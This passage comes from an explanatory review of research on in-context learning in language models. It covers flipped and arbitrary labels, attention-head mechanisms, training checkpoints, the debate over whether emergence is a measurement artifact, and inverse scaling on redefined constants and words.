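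The two head studies also disagree about induction heads. Yang and colleagues found that removing them did heavy damage, much like removing recognition heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw similar damage at first, but it disappeared when they kept the heads that scored highly on both measures. Yang and colleagues' induction heads also overlapped heavily with their recognition heads, which may explain part of their result.

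### Following both abilities through training

Wang and colleagues asked whether the two abilities interfere with each other during training. They tested each model at 16 training checkpoints and in its final version, using random labels to measure recognition and symbols to measure learning. They counted it as competition whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than a point between neighbouring checkpoints.

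They found competition in every model, in some more than half of the time. The Pythia family has six sizes, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, that share a training procedure. In this family, competition began earlier in larger models, but its average intensity fell sharply with size, except at 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model can use separate neurons for each ability. Across all models, those with more intense competition tended to do worse at ordinary in-context learning (correlation of −0.59).

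Opposite movements in the two scores are weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other, because scores that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half of the time. The measure also depends on how many checkpoints the researchers compare. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of steps that counted as competition was 12.5% with eight checkpoints, 37.5% with 16 and 53% with 32.

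Wang and colleagues also added together the predicted probabilities of two checkpoints of the same 1-billion-parameter model, the one best at recognition and the one best at learning. Averaged over 16 datasets, the pair scored 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for the final 1-billion-parameter model and 51.7% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Two checkpoints picked at random scored 52.7%. Most of the gain over the final small model therefore came from combining a prediction made with random labels and one made with symbols, and only about a third came from choosing specialised checkpoints. The result still suggests that a small model has more of both abilities than it shows in a single prompt.

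Gao and Gao followed the training of two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Both could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint. The last ability to appear was looking up a label by the class of its sentence. The larger model could do this by 630 billion training tokens, while the smaller one still could not after 4 trillion. This suggests a size threshold, though each score comes from thirty prompts of one type. Any such threshold would have to differ between model families, because Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than both models and has attention heads that look up labels by class.

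*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at different points in training on two other tasks, part-of-speech tagging and binary arithmetic. As training progressed, the task gradually became easier to identify from the model's internal state, and the model's performance with four demonstrations gradually improved.

### A shift in the balance of strength

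None of these accounts explains why models that can learn "foo" and "bar" as labels follow flipped labels at one size but not at another. The comparison within the Qwen3 family comes closest. Gao and Gao found that the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with size than the influence of word meaning. They then removed the heads in the upper half of each model one at a time, and found that some heads look up the matching labels while others suppress the influence of the label words' meaning. The table gives the summed effects of these single removals on the log-odds.

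| Parameters | Lookup heads | Total effect | Heads that hold down word meaning | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70 | 2.08 | 23 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 48 | 2.60 | 24 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 89 | 4.69 | 54 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 103 | 5.94 | 74 | 4.03 |

Both kinds of head exist in the smallest model. So does a signal that indicates whether any label in the prompt has repeated and switches the lookup on. The signal's strength showed no upward trend with model size. On this account, larger models have the same parts as smaller ones, but the parts that follow the demonstrations get stronger relative to the influence of the words. Bigelow and colleagues' formula similarly weighs evidence from the prompt against a starting preference.

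This would also explain why the two label tests give different results, because even weak lookup heads can determine the answer when the label words' usual meanings have almost no influence. Krishna Kumar calls label words "semantic anchors" that small models cannot remap, but if the answer depends on which influence is stronger, those meanings can be overridden.

Gao and Gao emphasize the heads that suppress word meaning, because their total effect rises with the log-odds of the flipped label at every size. But the total for the lookup heads also rises at every size, and four models are too few to tell which type matters more. The counts aren't fully comparable, because they screened 288 heads in the two smaller models and 640 in the two larger ones. Adding up the effects of removing heads one at a time can also misstate what the heads do together. The largest model they tested is also much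 smaller than the models that clearly overrode their priors in 2023.

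## Whether the change with size counts as emergence

Larger base models follow contradicting demonstrations more than smaller ones do. Whether that makes the behaviour emergent depends on which of three claims the word stands for:

- growth: models follow the demonstrated mapping more as they get larger;
- absence: below some size, models cannot follow it at all;
- abruptness: the ability arrives suddenly once models pass a certain size.

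An ability can improve with size without ever having been absent, and one that small models lack can appear gradually in larger ones. Whether either counts as emergence depends on the definition. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) takes the defining properties to be sharpness and unpredictability. The term is older in physics, where Ross McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025) defines an emergent property by novelty, as one that a whole system has and its parts do not. McKenzie treats discontinuity and unpredictability as separate traits that nobody has shown to be necessary, so by that standard an ability that arrived gradually could still be emergent.

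The claim that follow rates grow with model size has the best support, because the growth appears within the PaLM, Llama and Qwen3 families, whose models differ in size but little in training. It holds for base models given demonstrations, but the follow rates of the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models fell slightly with size.

Showing that small models lack the ability is harder. Many follow flipped labels less than 50% of the time, but most of these still shift their predictions towards the flipped labels, and Llama-3.1-8B passed 50% on film reviews with only eight demonstrations. The size at which models pass 50% also depends on the number of demonstrations. With unrelated labels, even small models succeed on easy tasks, so the ability is absent only on harder ones.

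Estimates of a threshold size can be very unstable too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a different behavior, in which small models working as agents repeat an action that has just failed. A line fitted to six models predicts that this behavior ends at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time shifts the estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and the paper presents the figure as a warning against such extrapolation. Any threshold for flipped labels in PaLM would have to be estimated from three models.

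Abruptness takes the most data to establish, because distinguishing a sudden improvement from a gradual one requires many models of closely spaced sizes. Wei, Wei and colleagues had only three sizes of PaLM, spaced about eightfold apart. PaLM's performance on RTE with unrelated labels improved somewhere between the two larger sizes, but these three sizes are too few to show whether it improved all at once or evenly over the three doublings in between.

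### How a yes-or-no score sharpens a gradual change

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the digits are independent, its score is about $p^5$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60, 70, 80 and 90% over five model sizes, the score rises from 3% to 8, 17, 33 and 59%. The smallest models look unable to do the task and the largest seem to have learned it quickly, although $p$ rose by 10 points each time.

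They tested this on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, improvement was smooth rather than sudden. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two measures. Both give either full credit or none, one for matching the whole answer exactly and the other for giving the right option the highest probability.

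Label tests use the second kind of score, which counts a model as right if it ranks the true label above the other one, however narrowly. For each test input, we can call the log-odds of the natural label over the flipped one the margin in favour of the prior. Suppose the margins across inputs form a bell curve with the same spread at every model size, and that the average margin falls evenly as models grow. Accuracy on the true labels is then the share of inputs whose margin is still positive.

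| Model | Average margin (standard deviations) | Accuracy on the true labels | Verdict at the 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 1.5 | 93% | keeps its prior |
| 2 | 0.75 | 77% | keeps its prior |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | at chance |
| 4 | −0.75 | 23% | overrides its prior |
| 5 (largest) | −1.5 | 7% | overrides its prior |

The margin falls by 0.75 at every step. Accuracy falls by 16, 27, 27 and 16 points, a little more steeply in the middle, and the verdict reduces the trend to a no followed by a yes. Most of the distortion in this example therefore comes from the verdict, and accuracy tracks the margin fairly well. It does so less well when the test inputs are more alike. If the margins are spread half as widely, the same fall in the average margin gives accuracies of 99.9, 93, 50, 7 and 0.1%, a much more abrupt change. So how abrupt a curve looks depends partly on how varied the dataset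 is.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 100 test inputs, the standard error is about 5 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 45%, which overrides its prior slightly, would score 50% or more about 18% of the time and appear not to override it. Averaging over several datasets reduces this problem, but it still affects claims about a single dataset, such as the PaLM result on RTE. Schaeffer and colleagues list small test sets and too few large models among the causes of apparent jumps, and the 2023 label experiments had both.

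The size effect is still real, because text-davinci-002 gave mostly flipped answers and changing the measure doesn't change a model's answers. The 50% line is also meaningful. It marks where the demonstrations begin to outweigh the prior for most inputs, a difference that a person using the model would notice. But the argument does weaken the case for inferring a sudden change inside the models from a clean split between "small" and "large" ones.

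Continuous measurements help show whether the change is emergent. Kossen and colleagues found that random labels shifted the probabilities of models whose accuracy hardly changed. In Gao and Gao's log-odds measurements of Qwen3, the flipped label overtook the natural one because the balance between two influences gradually shifted, and even the smallest model had both.

### Replies to the metric argument

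Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps with a score that divides the total change in performance by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. For a rising curve with performance $y_i$ at size $i$:

$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that this score can miss an obvious jump. In its example, four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared step is 100 and the emergence score is 85 / √100 = 8.5. Four evenly spaced results would score 3. The 8.5 is below the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used, despite the 70-point jump, because the median ignores the size of the largest step, which is the one that matters. So finding few emergent abilities by this method is weaker evidence against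 emergence than it seems.

Du and colleagues (2024) reply more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested models at successive points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last two are continuous measures of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. All three improved sharply once the model's pre-training loss, its error at predicting text, fell below a certain value. Du and colleagues concluded that continuous measures don't remove the tipping point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their resulting definition, that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

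This definition might suit the label experiments better than one based on parameter count. Loss depends on training as well as size, which might explain why newer models smaller than GPT-3 davinci overrode their priors when davinci did not. But losses are hard to compare between families trained on different text. The exams also test knowledge more than the use of demonstrations, so a tipping point on MMLU doesn't imply one on flipped labels.

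*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also reads the metric argument as mainly about prediction. If people call an ability emergent because nobody could have forecast it, they lose that reason once a continuous measure makes a forecast possible. Gao and Gao's figures allow a rough test of this on flipped labels. A straight line through the three smaller Qwen3 models, plotted against the logarithm of their size, predicts log-odds of about 0.5 in favour of the flipped label at 8 billion parameters. The measured value was 1.05, so the forecast has the right direction but is only about half as large as it should be. Three points are too few to tell whether the trend speeds up or the measurements are noisy.

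### Sudden learning within a single model

Most studies in this debate compare finished models of different sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, instead followed models through training. They used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size trained from different random starting weights (seeds). Each version had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

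They gave the models four simple tasks:

- repeating a string, such as completing the second "1 … 9" after seeing the first;
- finishing a word whose two halves had appeared earlier in the prompt;
- continuing a numbered list;
- naming the right person at the end of a sentence that mentions two people.

They counted a capability as present when the model gave the correct next token the highest probability, and they looked for the first checkpoint where it did.

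The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten versions at both 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models acquired the capabilities more often and, on average, earlier.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of individual heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a head reads from. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation, but its heads were reading from the wrong tokens. In small networks trained on artificial tasks,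 adding attention heads made the right pattern easier to learn. The researchers suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one.

A jump in probability is stronger evidence of abruptness than a jump in accuracy, but it isn't conclusive, because probability is a curved function of log-odds. If the log-odds of the right token rose evenly from −8 to −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2, its probability would go from 0.03% to 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%, so most of the change would seem to happen at the end. The best evidence that something inside the models changed quickly is that the jumps fell between neighbouring checkpoints and that the attention patterns changed with them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also uses continuous internal measures and reports discontinuous behaviour in small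 models.

There are other reasons for caution. Baherwani and colleagues defined each task by a single prompt, because performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times. A score averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. They describe the tasks as elementary. They tested no model above 410 million parameters and leave open whether the findings extend to larger ones.

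If label mappings develop in the same way, each model could learn to look up labels quite suddenly while the average ability of models rose smoothly with size, because a growing share of training runs would have made the jump before training ended. Experiments with one model per size could then be misleading. Suppose 30% of training runs at one size produce the ability, and 80% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size would find the ability only in the larger model 56% of the time, find no difference 38% of the time, and find it only in the smaller model 6% of the time. The first result would look like a threshold, even though the smaller size can also produce the ability.

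This applies more naturally to unrelated labels than to flipped ones. A model that lacks a mechanism for looking up a label by the class of its input has to guess between "foo" and "bar", so acquiring the mechanism could produce a visible jump in accuracy. With flipped labels, the examples must also override the model's prior, and a model can acquire the mechanism suddenly but still need much more training before they do.

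The checkpoint studies closest to the label tests don't settle this, because they measured other things. Wang and colleagues followed random labels and symbols through training. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on sequences of points, each generated by its own hidden rule. They cut the sequences into pieces, mixed the pieces together and marked each with a symbol for the sequence it came from. The symbols changed meaning from one training example to the next, so the model had to learn them from the context, as it would with "foo" and "bar". When a symbol reappeared, the model had to predict how that sequence resumed.

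Daniels and colleagues measured the squared error of the predictions, which is continuous. Fairly early in training, the model learned to continue a sequence after seeing one of its points. It learned to resume from the symbol alone much later, and the researchers describe the two as separate phase transitions. Their analysis of the weights found that the model used different circuits for the two abilities. They saw a similar gap in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, which could continue a translation before it could start one. This is evidence that models can learn to use arbitrary symbols late and quickly, at least in the case of a tiny model, though the task gave that model no prior to override.

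Testing flipped labels directly would require several training runs at each size, with the test repeated at many checkpoints and scored in log-odds. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used would allow this up to 410 million parameters. The same test would take far more compute at the sizes where the 2023 experiment found overriding.

### Redefined constants and words

A label's usual meaning is only one kind of prior. If large models were generally better at setting aside what they have learned, they should also do better when a prompt gives a familiar symbol a new value. Most of the evidence suggests otherwise.

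*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. In one winner, Redefine, the prompt gives a common symbol or word a new meaning and asks a simple question. For example, it redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows the prompt, and 3, which follows the usual meaning. On a sample of the 1,244 questions, human raters agreed with the intended answers every time.

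With no demonstrations, the largest model did worse than the smallest in every series tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to strong priors, meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Another winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance on it and below every GPT-3 model.

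Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, the model family that gave the clearest evidence of following flipped labels. The contest's data came out before the paper describing it. They added a 1-billion-parameter model, which had trained on much less text than the others. Some of their prompts contained one demonstration, with or without its reasoning written out.

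| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine, no demonstration | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one demonstration | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Redefine, one demonstration with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| Memo Trap, no demonstration | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, one demonstration | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |

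Without demonstrations, accuracy on Redefine fell by 27 points from the smallest model to the largest. With 1,244 questions, each score's standard error is under 1.5 points, so the decline is well beyond chance. A single demonstration removed the decline by raising the largest model's accuracy 25 points and lowering the smallest's by about 7, which left all four models within 5 points of one another. When the demonstration included reasoning, accuracy rose with size, partly because the smallest model did so badly with this kind of prompt.

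The PaLM family therefore shows opposite trends. Larger models were less likely to accept a new meaning stated in words, but more likely to follow flipped labels shown in 32 demonstrations. The results are consistent if both the prior and the weight given to demonstrations grow with size, as Gao and Gao measured in Qwen3. Without demonstrations, only the stronger prior has an effect, so larger models are less likely to accept the new meaning. With demonstrations, the greater weight given to them can offset the stronger prior.

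However, the comparison is imperfect because the demonstration in a Redefine prompt was another randomly chosen question from the dataset, usually with a different redefinition. It could show the model that it should take redefinitions literally, but it could not teach the new meaning, which the prompt had already stated. It probably helped the model recognise the kind of task, which is different from working out a swapped mapping from 32 labelled reviews.

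The trend on Memo Trap also reversed at the largest size. Across all 11 tasks, Wei, Kim and colleagues found that as PaLM grew, accuracy fell and then rose again on six, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. They suggest that medium-sized models become good at the misleading version of a task before large ones learn to ignore it. Redefine was among the four tasks where accuracy kept falling with the original prompts. These reversals are a reason not to extend any size trend, including the one for flipped labels, beyond the models tested.

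McKenzie and colleagues also ran the contest's tasks on checkpoints of an Anthropic model taken after 33.6 million to 400 billion training tokens. Their discussion of Redefine covers only fully trained models, but the released results could help show whether resistance to new meanings builds gradually during training.

Later results on constants agree with those of the original contest. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) redefined 15 mathematical and physical constants as well as common units. Some prompts gave π a new value, such as 4.5, 500 or −10, and others swapped it with another constant. A minute might become 100 seconds. The questions ranged from simple multiplication to problems that use a constant without naming it, and the models either answered freely or chose from a list.

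Larger models returned to the memorised values more often than smaller ones. Changing the style of the prompt altered how often this happened but never eliminated it. Larger models were also less likely to decline to answer when they could not do the task, so their mistakes came with more false confidence. Some of the harder questions are less clear, though. One asks for the surface area of the Earth after π has been given a new value. Redefining π doesn't change the Earth's size, so a model that gives the usual area may have a defensible reason. The easier questions, such as the value of π times 3, don't have this problem.

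Newer studies of redefined words provide less evidence about the effect of model size. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tells a model that "letter" means "mouse" and asks it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The instruction raised the probability of "letter" from 0% to 59% and lowered that of "mouse" from 18% to 2%. A stated redefinition can therefore override a word's ordinary meaning, but the result doesn't show whether larger models follow such redefinitions more readily.

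*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) looks at a practical form of the problem, in which a contract or other document gives a familiar word its own meaning. Its tests include GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. It measures how far a document's definition is from the meaning a model gives the word by default. Across 209 terms, this distance correlated only weakly (0.188) with how much supplying the definition changed the probability of the model's answer, so the size of the conflict with the prior explains little of the effect. On average, supplying the definition made a larger difference on artificial questions than on real contracts.
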